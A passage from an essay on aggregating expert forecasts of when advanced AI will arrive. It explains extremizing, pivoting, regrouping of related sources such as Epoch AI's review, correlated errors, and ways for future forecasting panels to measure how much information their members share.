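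Both methods can give a well-informed minority more influence than its size alone would. But Prelec's method requires voters to know roughly how popular an answer would be if it were wrong. A dermatologist who has seen many harmless moles may know how often colleagues mistake them for cancer, but nobody has comparable experience of how many AI researchers would expect human-level AI by 2040 if it weren't coming by then. The method is also designed to find the answer that current evidence best supports, which may still turn out to be wrong.

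### Moving probabilities toward 0% or 100%

An average of probabilities can be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. Satopää gives the example of a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Another sees only the blood test and also says 90%. The average is 90%, but a doctor who saw both good results would be more confident.

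Statisticians correct for this by extremizing, which means moving an average probability closer to 0% or 100%. The right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be two thirds, but if they saw separate flips, it should be four fifths. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so we can't work out the right answer from them alone.

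The same authors' model treats the evidence that will decide an outcome as a pool, from which each forecaster sees a part. Suppose two forecasters both give an event an 80% chance, and each has seen 30% of the pool. If the event was as likely as not before they saw any evidence, their combined forecast should be:

| Share of their evidence that they have in common | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| All of it | 80% |
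| Four fifths | 83% |
| Half | 89% |
| None | 99% |

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events from the ACE tournament. On a Brier scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25, the plain average scored 0.132 and the model scored 0.123. They report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because team members know a lot and share what they know. Panels whose AI experts have read the same reports probably need little extremizing too.

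Extremizing also requires a starting point, usually 50%, so it moves any forecast below 50% toward zero. For a risk like human extinction, that could be the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 5%. If they started from 50%, both found strong evidence against the event, and their combined forecast should be about 0.3%. If they started from 5%, neither found evidence either way, and it should stay at 5%. If they started from 1%, both found evidence for the event, and it should rise to about 22%. People disagree about where to start with extinction from AI, so the result of extremizing a set of 5% forecasts would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of starting point.

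Extremizing and pivoting are therefore much the same correction. Both move the average away from what the forecasters have in common, which is 2050 in the example of the ten forecasters and the starting probability here. Pivoting estimates that common point from the forecasters' guesses about each other's forecasts, while extremizing usually assumes it is 50%.

### Regrouping a published review

Reviews and dashboards of AI timelines often list several sources side by side, which makes them look like separate votes. Epoch AI published a review that combines five judgment-based forecasts, made between 2021 and 2023, of when general or transformative AI will arrive. Eight of its staff gave each source a weight according to how well calibrated they thought it was likely to be:

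| Source | Even chance by | Chance by 2050 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2039 | 63% | 23% |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 60% | 40% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2040 | 60% | 17% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 | 44% | 12% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 40% | 8% |

The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2045 and a 57% chance by 2050. Epoch AI warns that the sources define their events differently, so any combination of them is rough.

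Some of the sources are also related. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus, and these two sources together have 63% of the weight. Cotra based her forecast on her own published model, and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on several of the models the review covers. The AI Impacts survey, with 738 respondents, has the least obvious connection to the others and the lowest weight. Epoch AI says most of its staff knew Metaculus and Samotsvety and trusted them fairly highly, so the weights may partly reflect which communities the staff belonged to.

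If we instead put Metaculus and Samotsvety in one group, Cotra and Karnofsky in another and the survey in a third, and weight the groups equally, the average date is 2050, five years later than Epoch AI's figure. The groups' own average dates are 2041, 2050 and 2059. The chance by 2050 falls from 57% to 51%, and the chance by 2030 from 25% to 20%.

This doesn't make 2050 the better forecast. Equal weights give a third of the total to a survey of AI authors, who in several cases have expected much slower progress than occurred. Good weights would account for both accuracy and overlap. But the exercise shows that overlap can matter more than the averaging formula. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the odds, but an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities for 2050 would also have given 57%.

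Overlap has a larger effect on the uncertainty. Suppose each of the five dates typically misses by 20 years, which is about what Cotra's range implies, the narrowest of the five. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average of the three groups has these ranges:

| Error correlation within groups | Error correlation between groups | Typical error | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 years | 2038–2062 |
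| 0.8 | 0 | 11 years | 2036–2064 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 14 years | 2032–2068 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 17 years | 2028–2072 |

The central date is 2050 in every row, but the range nearly doubles. The chance that AI arrives before 2030 rises from 2% in the top row to 12% in the bottom one. A reader who wrongly treated the sources as independent would give far too little probability to both early and very late dates.

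Epoch AI avoided this mistake. Its combined forecast has a wide 80% range, from 2025 to 2107, because averaging probabilities or odds with weights that add up to 100% doesn't narrow the range when sources agree. For example, averaging five copies of one forecast gives the same forecast. The related sources still affected where the combined forecast was centred.

A current dashboard would have the same problems with newer numbers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2029 and 50% by 2033, as of February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts a similar-sounding question, and their median date was 2050. But they were predicting when most LEAP panelists would agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The Metaculus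 date has no such condition, so part of the 17-year gap may come from the difference between the questions. The average of the two dates, about 2041, would not answer either question.

A dashboard should also show its groups separately, because a combined median can hide a worried minority. 80,000 Hours compares AI forecasts to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. The median expert thinks it is safe, but nobody should board it on that basis. If the worried experts had all read the same inspection report, their warnings would amount to one, but the report could still be right and passengers would still want to investigate it.

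### When a simple average is good enough

A simple average can be the best choice when nobody knows how the sources' errors are correlated. Suppose one source typically misses by 10 years and another by 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best weights are 72% and 28%, which give a typical error of 9.6 years. Equal weights give 9.8 years, so knowing the correlation exactly would reduce the typical error by only about three months.

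Getting the correlation wrong can increase the error much more. An analyst who thought it was 0.9 would give the better source a weight of 129% and the other −29%. The combined forecast would then typically miss by 11.1 years, which is worse than using the better source alone. A few dozen resolved questions are too few to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one that is much higher or lower, and most pairs of AI sources share fewer than that.

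Simple averages also work well at both extremes of overlap. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, notes that they are optimal when forecasters draw on independent and equally good sources. Satopää finds that they can also work well when forecasters rely on very similar information. The ten forecasters' average would have been exactly right if there had been no report or if the report had been the only evidence. The average was wrong because each forecaster combined the shared report with their own evidence.

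A reasonable default is to average sources within each group of closely related ones, then average the groups, and keep a range at least as wide as a typical source's. Extremizing or pivoting needs some evidence about what the forecasters share, such as their guesses about each other's forecasts. Without that evidence, the plain average may be too cautious, but it avoids counting repeated evidence as new.

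Combining LEAP's forecasts differently could not have avoided some of its errors. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, a level it had reached by April. He says his own early forecasts were often halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024, and that the faster one continued. If many panelists also chose a midpoint between the two trends, reweighting their forecasts would have changed little.

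### Measuring overlap in future studies

Organisers could collect much of the missing information when they ask for forecasts. The simplest change is to ask for a sealed first answer, as Estimize chose to do after its experiment with Da and Huang. A panel could give its members the definitions they need but hold back other people's forecasts and any background estimates until they had answered, then show them this material and ask again. Asking twice takes longer, but doing it for a random selection of questions would be enough to show how much the material changes people's forecasts.

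The sealed round is also the right time to ask members to guess the average of the others' forecasts. Nobody can copy that average from a screen yet, so the gap between members' forecasts and their guesses may reflect what information they believe they share.

After members give their sealed answers, the panel could show them a list of well-known reports and forecasts and ask which ones they had read. Including an invented title would show how many people claim to have read things they haven't. Members could also estimate how many of the others had read each item. Comparing those estimates with the actual numbers would directly test the assumption that pivoting most depends on. If 70% of a panel had read a report but its readers thought that only 30% had, they would be treating shared evidence as private, and pivoting would overcorrect.

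Platforms and panels could count their shared members by sending scrambled versions of members' email addresses to a neutral third party, which would publish only the number that matched. This count would be a minimum, because it would miss people who use different addresses. Organisers should also record how they found each person, because two panels with no members in common can still recruit from the same community.

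Releasing individual forecasts, with names replaced by permanent codes, would help most. Outside researchers could then count each person once and separate changes of opinion from changes in membership. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* already tracks people who publish forecasts under their own names. It shows that three researchers at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved earlier again in 2026. These are real changes of opinion, but the three work together, so their shifts are not independent signals.

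*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows that if forecasts are well calibrated, the covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much information they share. The paper's method beat standard averages on geopolitical questions and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. It requires the same people to answer many questions, as LEAP's members do. As with the two thermometers in the garden, a high covariance wouldn't prove that two people share a mistake.

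Even if codes replace names, readers might recognise a panelist who has published the same unusual forecasts elsewhere. Organisers could reduce this risk by rounding the forecasts and releasing them a year late, or by running outside researchers' calculations themselves and publishing only the results.
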